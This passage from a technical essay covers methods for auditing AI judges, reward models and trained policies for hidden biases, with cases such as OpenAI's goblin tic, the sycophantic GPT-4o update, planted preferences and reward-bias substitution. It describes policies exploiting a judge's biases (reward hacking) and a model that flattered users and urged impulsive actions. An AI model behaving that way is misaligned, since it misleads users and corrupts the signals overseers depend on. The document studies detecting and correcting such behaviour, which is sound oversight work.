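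Results were more mixed on the preference pairs selected for sycophancy or misalignment. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE three times for each of five models and had an AI auditor guess the trait from each recovered prompt. For almost every model, the auditor identified the trait from at least one run, and random preference data almost never produced a false alarm. But single runs could fail completely. One prompt recovered from the sycophancy data contained a film recommendation, and another mixed flattery with remarks about carbohydrates.

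All the datasets in these tests were built to carry a hidden trait. Hu and colleagues warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effects. In a set of 100,000 ordinary verdicts, the most prominent effect would probably be the judge's general idea of a good answer, which could hide a slight preference. A developer can still run SALVE several times and have people read the recovered prompts, since each is only a few sentences long. Any trait the readers suspect needs a direct test, because a prompt may describe a trait that the data doesn't carry.

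## How is a bias found when nobody knows what to look for?

Counting which way disagreements lean works only if the auditor knows which feature to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which nobody knew. The company's models had begun regularly mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and staff traced this to a reward used in training.

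### The goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. A few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger rise with GPT-5.4.

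In its second analysis, OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did elsewhere.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality immediately stood out, because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

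OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the model wrote the rewarded tic more often, and some of its responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the tic even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

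OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex telling the model not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

### What the goblin case can and can't show about judges

OpenAI doesn't say what kind of reward this was. Its terms "reward signal" and "Nerdy personality reward" could refer to a language-model judge, a trained reward model or a fixed rule. Redwood Research's review described OpenAI's graders as language models, and playfulness is hard to score by rule, so an AI judge is plausible but unconfirmed.

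If the reward came from an AI judge, a human spot-audit would probably have missed the problem. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a reviewer reading one pair would have had no reason to object. The comparison that exposed the problem used only the existing scores and a way to sort responses by feature, so nobody had to re-grade anything.

But that comparison can't show that the reward for goblins was too high. A response with a goblin metaphor may have been more playful, which is what the reward was meant to encourage. To measure the reward's bias, people would have to grade the same pairs for playfulness and see how much less often they chose the goblin response than the reward did.

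OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. A reward with no bias would favour them in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1.3% of the time. That is good evidence of bias if somebody already suspected the reward, but weaker evidence if the reward was picked from many because of this result. If Codex had compared 50 unbiased rewards, at least one would have reached 16 about half the time. The concentration of goblins among Nerdy users is separate evidence, and it makes OpenAI's conclusion much more credible.

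### Testers' impressions and the GPT-4o update

In an earlier episode, OpenAI's review missed a problem with an update to GPT-4o. The update, released on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI soon withdrew the update, and its *expanding on sycophancy* explains why the review failed to catch the problem.

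OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and people seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users. Some expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not listed sycophancy among the things to look for in hands-on testing, and no evaluation used for launch decisions tracked it. The company released the update and later concluded that the testers had noticed something important. In his blog post *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' impressions.

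A larger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the responses, and users can like flattery. Adding users would only have made that measurement more precise. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals. At least part of the bias therefore seems to have come from people rather than an AI judge.

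The testers' impressions weren't evidence of sycophancy either. "Slightly off" doesn't describe a specific behavior, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers had said the same about updates that turned out fine. An impression becomes useful when someone finds a way to count what prompted it, as the safety researcher's colleagues did with "goblin". For GPT-4o, staff could have asked each question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and counted how often the model sided with the user.

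Spot-audits can collect such impressions with little extra work. A developer can ask reviewers to write down anything odd that keeps recurring, then count how often each suspected pattern appears in verdicts the reviewers haven't seen.

### Turning verdicts into written principles

Software can also propose patterns. The simplest approach is to look for features that are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. *UNMASK* (2026) did this on RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences, without telling the software which features to look for. It found that markdown headers predicted the label on factuality questions, length predicted it even on questions built to have no single best answer (odds ratio 2.0), and apologetic refusals predicted it on safety questions (odds ratio 161).

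Some of these findings may not be biases, although *UNMASK* presents them as known biases that the search recovered. A search for associations finds whatever predicts a verdict, including good reasons for it. For example, refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so refusals should predict the label on safety questions.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a language model put the patterns into words. Constitutional AI starts from written principles and produces preferences, and this method runs the other way:

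1. A language model reads pairs of responses with their verdicts and suggests principles that could explain them.
2. A second model groups similar principles, and the method keeps one from each group.
3. A language model tests how well the remaining principles reproduce the verdicts, and the method keeps the best ones.

The method looks for the list of at most n principles with the highest agreement. Agreement is the share of the original verdicts that a language model reproduces when it follows the list. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, reports that the method detected novel biases in feedback data and revealed differences between individual users and between groups. Feedback Forensics, the toolkit behind the earlier MultiPref comparison, builds on this method.

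High agreement doesn't prove that the judge followed the listed principles, because different lists can reproduce the same verdicts. Choosing principles to maximise agreement also tends to miss slight biases. In the running example, "choose the more deferential response" reproduces 53% of the judge's verdicts on evenly matched pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. A principle about accuracy would match the judge's verdicts far more often, so a short list would probably leave deference out.

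An auditor can improve the chance of finding a bias by running the method only on pairs where the judge and the reviewer disagree. This largely filters out the legitimate principles that people share with the judge. The tilted judge described earlier picked the deferential response against the reviewer in 15% of pairs and did the reverse in 10%, so it picked the deferential response in 60% of the disagreements.

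### Testing explanations by editing the responses

An explanation that fits the verdicts may still be wrong about what the judge responds to. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) test explanations by editing responses. They train a language model to read two responses that a reward model scored differently and suggest which feature the reward model favored, such as definitive wording. A second model adds that feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls.

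He and colleagues first trained their explainer to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then trained it further to prefer passing explanations to failing ones. They tested it on three reward models, using 300 new pairs for each model and three explanations per pair.

| Source of the explanations | Share that passed both edits |
|---|---|
| Attributes chosen from a fixed list | 19–23% |
| GPT-4o | 35–38% |
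| Explainer trained only to imitate GPT-4o | 25–40% |
| Explainer also trained on the results of edits | 38–48% |

Even the best version failed more often than it passed. A clumsy edit can change a score for other reasons, so some failures may be the editor's fault. Some passes may also be luck, because a quarter of meaningless explanations will pass both edits if a meaningless edit is equally likely to raise or lower a score.

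The researchers then applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. After filtering and merging the explanations, they arrived at six candidate biases:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or technical language
- restating the user's details or emotional framing
- adding uses that nobody asked about
- definitive or urgent wording
- precise-looking ranges of uncertainty

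Definitive wording and emotional mirroring come close to value biases. However, the explainer's training data included Bharadwaj and colleagues' exaggerated rewrites, which were built around known biases such as length and jargon, so it had some guidance on what to look for.

To see whether the candidates were useful, He and colleagues retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse response had one of the six features. Its score on JudgeBiasBench rose from 69.0 to 74.5, while the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it only to 70.1. On another test of resistance to superficial tricks, the score rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but ordinary data brought it to 76.2. The first comparison is decent evidence that the explainer had found real weaknesses. Most of the gain on the second test came from having more data.

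### An agent that reads training logs

During reinforcement learning, a bias in the judge can show up as a change in what the policy writes. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent to look for such changes in CHERRL, their environment where the judge has known biases. The agent sees the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics from each training step, but not which part of the score comes from the added bias. It compares early and late responses, guesses at a shortcut the policy has learned, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began.

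Wang and colleagues tested two versions on the six runs in which the policy had learned to exploit the bias. Both versions raised an alarm in all six. The better one cost about five cents per run, and its estimate of when exploitation began was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which read three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps without comparing steps, missed three of the six runs.

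The agent was less reliable at naming the bias. The table gives the labels it produced with two different Qwen models.

| Bias added to the judge | Label with Qwen3.5-plus | Label with Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Words, instructions | "Empower" spam | Repetition of "empower" phrases |
| Words, health | Length inflation | Self-praise |
| Tone, health | Padding with meta-commentary | Wordiness |
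| Layout, instructions | Format template | Format template |
| Self-praise, instructions | Meta-commentary | Signalling compliance |
| Self-praise, health | Self-praise | Format template |

With Qwen3.5-397B, three of the six labels are plainly wrong. For the word bias on health questions, both versions correctly cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence but mislabeled the bias. A developer who read only the label would have corrected the judge for length or self-praise and left the bias in place.

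A general-purpose coding agent running on Claude Haiku made a worse mistake. In the self-praise run on health questions, it raised an alarm about growing length about 300 steps before exploitation began, and the alarm still counted as a detection.

Wang and colleagues report no results for runs without exploitation, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. An agent that raised an alarm on every run would also have caught all six. By the rule of three, it would take about 60 clean runs without an alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

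### A bias that nobody had planted

Automated auditors can repeatedly report the same false finding. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. They then had Petri, an AI agent that questions other models, look for a preference without telling it what the preference was. In 30 separate sessions per model, Petri named the owl preference in 37% of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33%.

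The auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in roughly a quarter of sessions, for owl and Fanta models alike, though the researchers had not planted one. This was its only conclusion in about 60% of those sessions. The instructions may have encouraged such reports, because they told Petri that the model had a hidden preference and asked it to name that preference.

A finding that turns up in a quarter of sessions has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in ten sessions, so a single report isn't proof. Talaei and colleagues therefore measure how consistently separate sessions recover the same preference. This helps against one-off errors but not recurring ones. With 30 sessions, a preference reported in 37% of them and one reported in 25% differ by only three or four sessions.

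Auditing the original model with the same instructions would help more. If the nuclear-energy finding appeared there too, the hidden training could not have caused it. The finding might still reflect a real preference, since a model can have preferences that nobody planted, and those are the ones that matter to someone auditing a judge. Testing the model directly on many pairs of responses that differ in their view of nuclear energy would settle whether the preference is real.

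Talaei and colleagues' own method strengthens the hidden preference before the search. They train a small add-on to the original model to imitate the suspect one. The add-on has too little capacity to copy every difference, so it mainly learns the strongest consistent one. Petri then identified the owl preference in 70% of sessions and the Fanta preference in all of them. With Qwen models, the figures were 40% and 47%. A developer could try this on a judge it had trained from a known starting model.

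### The statistical price of a search

Searching through many features produces false findings even when every measurement is sound. If a judge has no bias on any of 1,000 features, testing each at the usual 5% level will flag about 50 of them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 features, each must pass at 0.005%, which raises the threshold for z from 1.96 to 4.06. The formula for a slight bias then becomes

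n ≈ (4.06 + 0.84)² d / δ² ≈ 24 d / δ²,

where d is the share of discordant verdicts and δ the net tilt. The multiplier for a single feature was 7.84, so the search takes about three times as many re-grades. The table gives the number needed to detect a 2-point tilt with 80% power, when disagreement is 25% and every pair differs in the feature.

| Features tested | Threshold for z | Re-grades | Compared with one feature |
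|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 4,900 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.81 | about 8,300 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.48 | about 11,700 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | about 15,000 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | about 18,300 | 3.7 |

Testing more features requires only slightly more re-grades, because the same re-grades can be used for every feature. Going from 1,000 features to 10,000 adds only about a fifth. But an audit planned without correcting for the number of features tested will be much too small. An audit of 4,900 verdicts has an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point tilt in one feature named in advance, but only about a 10% chance if that feature is one of 1,000 being tested.

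The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features are correlated, as length and formality often are. It also requires the auditor to know how many features the search covered, and nobody can count the possibilities that a reviewer or a language model passed over while reading.

### Proposing on one half and confirming on the other

The auditor can split the re-graded verdicts into two halves. People and software can search the first half for any pattern they like. Before opening the second half, the auditor writes a short list of candidate biases, with the expected direction of each and exact instructions for labelling it. The test on the second half then has to correct only for the number of biases on the list, not for every pattern examined in the first half.

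A suspected bias has to be tested on fresh verdicts because the largest of many chance results can look like a real bias. Suppose the first half contains 2,500 re-grades and the judge has no bias. Each feature's measured tilt has a standard error of 1 point, so the largest tilt among 1,000 unrelated features will typically be about 3.4 points. In the second half, the same feature's tilt will usually be between −2 and +2 points.

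All verdicts on one prompt should go into the same half. Otherwise a quirk of a few prompts can suggest a candidate in the first half and appear to confirm it in the second. If the auditor rewords a candidate after seeing the second half, the new version should be tested on new data.

Splitting doesn't save re-grades. In the running example's 5% audit, with 2,500 verdicts in each half and five candidates on the list, the second half can reliably detect a tilt of 3.4 points. Testing 1,000 features on all 5,000 verdicts with Bonferroni does almost as well, at 3.5 points. The biased feature also has to make the list. If the auditor lists the five largest tilts from the first half, a feature with a 3.4-point tilt makes it only about 70% of the time.

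A better plan is to look for candidates among the 95,000 verdicts that nobody re-graded. In a sample that large, the judge's rate of choosing a feature has a standard error of only about 0.16 points, so chance hardly affects it. Most features the judge favours will be signs of quality, a problem *UNMASK* also ran into. People can separate the biases from the signs of quality in the audit, because all 5,000 re-grades are available for confirmation. With five candidates, those re-grades are enough to reliably detect a tilt of 2.4 points.

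The developer still needs specially written prompts to confirm a rare bias, such as the loyalty to employers in the running example, because 2,500 re-grades would contain only two or three cases.

### Search tools that share the judge's blind spots

An AI search tool may miss a preference that it shares with the judge. It might never propose the preference as a candidate bias, or it might propose it and then discard it because it classifies it as a sign of quality. He and colleagues' pipeline has the second risk, because an AI model helped decide which explanations were unrelated to the quality of a response. A model that classifies deference as good manners could remove it from the list.

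None of these experiments tests the objection. In CHERRL, the agent and the judge were both Qwen models, and the agent still found every exploited bias. But Wang and colleagues had added those biases by instruction, so there is no reason to think the agent shared them. A proper test would be to take a preference that people had already found in a whole family of models and check whether a tool from that family reported it. One possible starting point is Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models are biased towards the styles of particular language models.

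The objection has less force for tools that only count. A model with a preference for goblins could still count them correctly. Word frequencies and exhaustive token search can suggest candidate biases without relying on another model's judgement of quality. When language models make the suggestions, a developer can use several from different families and have people read the full list before discarding anything. People may share the preference too, but they can more easily question a written description such as "favours the more deferential answer" than a single verdict that favours such an answer.

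Planting known biases gives a rough measure of how well a tool finds them, as it does for human reviewers. CHERRL's agent found all six planted biases, but its true detection rate could still be as low as 61%. That estimate applies only to biases like the planted ones, which were strong, visible in the text and not shared by the searching model.

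## Is it better to audit the judge or the model it trains?

Most of the audits described so far test the judge. But the judge's biases matter only through their effect on the policy, so a developer could have people read the policy's responses instead.

### Three places to look

The earliest check tests the judge on a fixed set of responses before training starts, when the judge is still easy to change. But the policy will go on to produce different responses (its *policy-induced distribution*), and a judge that grades the fixed set well can grade these badly.

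During training, people can re-grade the judge's verdicts on the policy's current responses. This can expose errors that the judge makes only on new kinds of response, but the audit loses power as the policy becomes more biased, because fewer pairs differ in the favoured feature. If half the policy's responses are deferential, half of all random pairs differ, and detecting a 2-point tilt takes about 9,800 re-grades. If 92% are deferential, only 15% of pairs differ, and detecting the same tilt takes about 33,000 re-grades, rising to about 250,000 at 99%.

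After some training, people can compare the policy's responses with an earlier model's. Both models answer the same prompts, and the readers see the answers in random order without knowing which model wrote them. This comparison measures the effect the developer cares about. However, it comes after the developer has paid for the training, doesn't identify the cause of a change, and misses any bias the earlier model already had.

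### A bias that moves instead of disappearing

Suppose an audit finds that the judge favours long answers, and the developer corrects the scores for length. A second audit on the same test set then finds no preference for length. The policy may still get worse, because training now pushes harder on some other feature that the judge rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) named this problem and proves that no score calculated on a fixed audit set can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has shifted to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set, as perfect human reviewers would.

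The proof describes each response by three numbers, which could stand for its length, its confidence and its real quality. The judge's reward is the sum of all three, and the correction takes length out. In the audit set the three numbers are unrelated to one another. In the starting policy's own responses, length may be related to the other two. When the numbers follow bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy has a simple form, and removing the reward for length changes the policy's averages by

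change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β,

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β,

where β is the price of moving away from the starting model. If the starting policy's longer answers tend to be better, for example, removing the reward for length lowers quality. The table gives the four starting policies in the proof, with 0.1 standing for any small positive correlation.

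| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | none | +0.5/β | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Better quality, with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | none | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same judge, correction and audit set, so every score on the audit set is the same. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an untargeted feature as substitution, and in their example that feature becomes less common. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would instead rise by 0.5/β, which is closer to the problem they describe.

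The theorem requires an audit set that differs from the starting policy's responses. If the set consists of those responses and the developer knows β, an auditor can estimate what the trained policy will write by weighting each response by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. This works only if training doesn't move the policy far. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 and β is 0.1, 1,000 weighted responses give about as much information as 370 unweighted ones. If β is 0.02, a few responses carry nearly all the weight.

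Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring the policy with and without the correction does separate the four results. This is almost true by definition, because they define the results by changes in the policy's quality and untargeted features, but it is still a useful guide to what to measure. In their survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough to show that a bias had gone. Twelve found that the policy improved but did not report a full set of untargeted features, and even a full set would include only the features somebody had thought to list.

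### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

To look for substitution in real training, Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, for 600 steps. A Skywork reward model acted as the judge, and the policy's reward was

judge's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

They trained four policies at each of three values of λ, then gave them 1,000 multiple-choice and 1,000 trivia questions. For each trivia question, the policy also stated the probability that its answer was right.

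| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But the policies trained with the strongest penalty got far more trivia questions wrong, while their stated confidence rose slightly and became less useful for predicting which answers were right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

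The evidence that reward pressure moved onto confidence is weaker. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only four. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models tend to mark down anyway, but they did not test whether the judge rewarded confidence in these responses. The accuracy figure for λ = 8 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. On either interpretation, tests of the trained policy revealed the damage, and checking only that the penalty had reduced the reward for length would not have.

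A second experiment tested a published length correction by Huang and colleagues on five reward models. Across all prompts, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers. On school mathematics, one reward model's accuracy at picking an answer from several candidates fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A correction by Fein and colleagues worked better and improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models. Spot-audits of pairwise verdicts already compare responses to the same prompt, and audits of single scores need to do the same.

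Fixed test sets still have some value. In an experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policies' results when the reward model only picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. A developer can use such scores to reject a poor judge, but reward models with similar scores produced noticeably different policies.

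### A bias that grows under an unbiased judge

A bias can also spread when the judge has no preference for it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) started with models whose better responses tended to contain an unwanted feature, such as a certain word or praise for a brand. In the main experiment, the feature was a word and the judge was GPT-4.1. Given pairs of responses that differed mainly in whether they contained the word, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79.4% of the time. But among the responses written by the model being trained, those with the word were usually better, so they usually won. After training on these verdicts, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to 100%.

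Human re-grading would not have revealed a fault in the judge. When Hahm and colleagues had people label responses under the same procedure, only the preferred response contained the word in 36% of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected one did in about 1%. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, the figures were 41% and 0.1%. People and the judge both rewarded quality, and the better responses were more likely to contain the word.

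Hahm and colleagues then tried four independent reward models, all of which preferred text without the word in constructed comparisons. The word still became more common. This test used only *best-of-N* selection, in which the policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. When the researchers removed the link between the word and quality, the word's share stopped growing. With only a weak link, choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share from 11% to 33%.

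The researchers deliberately trained the link into the starting models and say it is an open question whether it arises in ordinary training, but milder links are plausible. In the running example, deferential answers are often good, so training could make the policy more deferential even with a perfectly balanced judge. The exp(b/β) formula gives only the extra deference caused by the judge's bias. Comparing the policy with its starting model measures the total change in deference.

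The same study illustrates why re-grading current responses loses power. Hahm and colleagues collected fresh comparisons from trained policies that used the word almost everywhere, and most pairs had it in both responses.

### Finding the cause

If the policy becomes more deferential, the cause could be the judge, another reward, examples used in fine-tuning, or a link between deference and quality. In the goblin case, people first noticed the words in the model's responses, but OpenAI had to compare reward scores to find a source it could remove. A developer who tests only the policy may know that something is wrong but not what to fix.

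The most direct way to test a judge for a particular preference is to use *constructed pairs* of responses, which differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. Ordinary responses are less informative because features occur together. If cheerful responses also have fewer spelling mistakes, a judge that scores only spelling will appear to reward cheerfulness.

A language model can construct pairs by rewriting responses, but it tends to change other things too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos. A reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and corrected the typos unasked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that the reward model dislikes opening vowels. Reber and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite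 to begin with a vowel again. The score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter made no difference.

Reber and colleagues' method compares the two rewrites, and Bharadwaj and colleagues later used it for their exaggerated responses. In the film-review experiment, Reber and colleagues added more and more typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimates from the original reviews and from a single rewrite moved away from zero. Creating both rewrites for 25,000 reviews cost about $60. When they tested leading reward models, comparing ordinary responses gave much larger effects for length than their method did, so part of the apparent preference for length came from other features of long answers.

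The method assumes that unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is reasonable for corrected spelling but less so for values. Making an answer more deferential often adds apologies and qualifications, and making it less deferential removes them. The two texts therefore differ in length as well as deference, and a second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference. People should read a sample of the pairs before trusting the result.

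Changing the prompt instead of the response avoids errors introduced by rewriting. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which a Skywork reward model scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. The size of the difference depended on which prompt the response was originally written for, because the model also gave higher scores to content tailored to the prompt. An auditor who tested only responses written for one group would have mixed up these two effects.

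Constructed pairs work best alongside human judgements. When He and colleagues searched for biases in a reward model, they kept an explanation only if it passed their editing test and the reward model's scores had also contradicted a clear human preference on that pair. The editing test shows that a feature affects the score, and the human preference gives some reason to think it shouldn't.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced biases a step further back, to the reward models' training data. When only one response in a training pair used a list or similar structure, the human annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then added pairs in which the exaggerated response was always the worse one and retrained the models. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated responses fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, with no overall loss on a standard benchmark.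 But both measurements come from fixed pairs, so by Lamparth and colleagues' argument, we can't tell from them whether a policy trained on the corrected models would be better.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has a similar limit, because it is unclear how strongly a reward model's sensitivity to a feature will affect a policy trained on that model. Someone also has to name the feature before constructing the pairs.

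### How many responses must people read?

Suppose a feature appears in a share p₁ of the earlier model's responses and p₂ of the policy's. To detect the difference with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, people have to read about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

responses from each model. A rise from 1% to 11% takes about 85 from each, or just over 100 with an exact test, which is safer for small counts. A rise from 1% to about 1.6% takes about 5,000. Detecting a judge's tilt of 2 points takes 4,900 re-grades, so checking the judge can look no harder than checking the policy.

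However, these figures describe biases of different sizes. The next table compares the two audits on the same bias, using the amplification formula with β = 0.02 and a feature that would appear in 1% of responses without the bias. For the re-grades, we assume that people and the judge disagree on 25% of pairs and that every pair differs in the feature.

| Bonus b | How often the judge picks the feature, other things equal | Re-grades needed to detect the judge's tilt | Feature's share after training | Responses needed from each model |
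|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | about 314,000 | 1.6% | about 5,000 |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | about 78,000 | 2.7% | about 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 51.25% | about 12,500 | 11% | about 85 |
| 0.08 | 52% | 4,900 | 36% | about 16 |

If training amplifies the bias this much, reading the policy's responses takes far less work than auditing the judge. The advantage is even larger than the table shows, because when only 1% of responses have the feature, about 2% of random pairs differ in it. The judge audit would then need fifty times as many re-grades, unless someone first selected the pairs that differ.

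Auditing the model loses its advantage if the policy absorbs little of the judge's bias. In the canary experiment, only 17% to 23% of the reward model's preference reached the policy by the researchers' measure. At that rate, a 2-point tilt in the judge would raise a feature from 50% of responses to about 50.4%, and detecting the change would take about 245,000 responses from each model. A change that small does little harm in itself, but the biased judge remains in use, and a longer run or a weaker KL penalty could increase the effect later.

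A program can count some features without human readers. Hahm and colleagues counted their chosen word and the brand names this way, and a program could also count mentions of goblins. With 100,000 responses from each model, a program would detect a word's rise from 1% to about 1.13% of responses. A person would still have to judge whether the word was out of place, as OpenAI's staff did when they decided that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

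Deference is harder to count, and when it is rare, labelling errors greatly increase the number of responses needed. Suppose readers recognise 90% of deferential responses and wrongly flag 5% of the others. Detecting a rise from 1% to 11% then takes about 190 responses from each model, compared with 85 if the labels were perfect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.6% takes about 31,000, compared with 5,000. An AI model could label that many, but people would have to check whether it made the same kinds of error on both models' responses. If it mistook the new policy's politer style for deference, its labels would show a rise that hadn't happened.

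### Dividing the effort

The evidence favours spending more human time on the policy than on random samples of the judge's verdicts. Slight biases are easier to see after training has amplified them, and only the policy's responses can reveal a bias that has shifted or that spread through a link with quality. Targeted tests of the judge are still worthwhile before training and again when something in the policy changes. Suppose the developer in the running example can collect 5,000 human judgements. The following way of dividing them is a matter of judgement.

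About 1,000 could go on constructed pairs before training, with 100 pairs for each of ten value biases the developer can name. People check that the rewrites changed the intended trait and grade the pairs blind. A hundred pairs reveal a bias of about 20 points even if people and the judge disagree on half of them. That is enough to detect the strong preferences for exaggerated flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, but not slight preferences.

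The developer can then simulate the training with little compute. The starting model writes 16 responses to each prompt, the judge picks the best, and a program or a few readers count which features have become more common. Lamparth and colleagues recommend such a test, or a short training run, with at least two different starting models. The simulation reveals some of what a policy audit would, before the developer commits to a full run. It can't reveal behaviour that the policy learns later in training but the starting model never produces.

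During training, another 2,000 judgements could cover 500 responses from the starting model and 500 from the policy at each of three checkpoints. After correction for testing ten features at three checkpoints, this sample would reliably detect a feature whose frequency rose from 1% to about 6% of responses, or from 50% to about 63%. Programs can also track words, length and layout over many more responses. Human readers should grade quality and accuracy too, since the length penalty mostly harmed those.

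The developer would reserve the remaining 2,000 re-grades for finding causes. If the policy becomes more deferential, people re-grade the judge's verdicts on pairs that differ in deference, preferably from early in training, when such pairs are still common. With 2,000 re-grades, they can detect a tilt of about 3 points. If they find one, the developer corrects the judge and measures the policy again, including features that the correction did not target. If they don't, the developer should look for a link between deference and quality, or a problem in the other training data, before changing the judge.

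Either kind of audit needs specially written prompts to detect the rare bias towards loyalty to an employer. To audit the policy, people can ask both models about wrongdoing at work and compare the advice. If the share of answers that advised loyalty rose from 20% to 40%, about 80 answers from each model would be enough to detect the increase.

A developer who publishes a preference dataset, or supplies a judge to many other teams, can't inspect every policy that results, so they should put most of the effort into auditing the judge instead. The same applies if one badly trained policy could do serious harm before anybody had compared it with the old one. Comparing the two models is also weak evidence when the old one learned from the same judge, because both may share the bias. The developer then needs an older model for comparison, or a written standard for how often the behaviour should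 appear.

A model can pick up preferences from text unrelated to them, such as the lists of numbers in the subliminal learning experiments. Re-grading the judge's verdicts on such text reveals nothing about those preferences, so human effort is better spent questioning the trained model directly.
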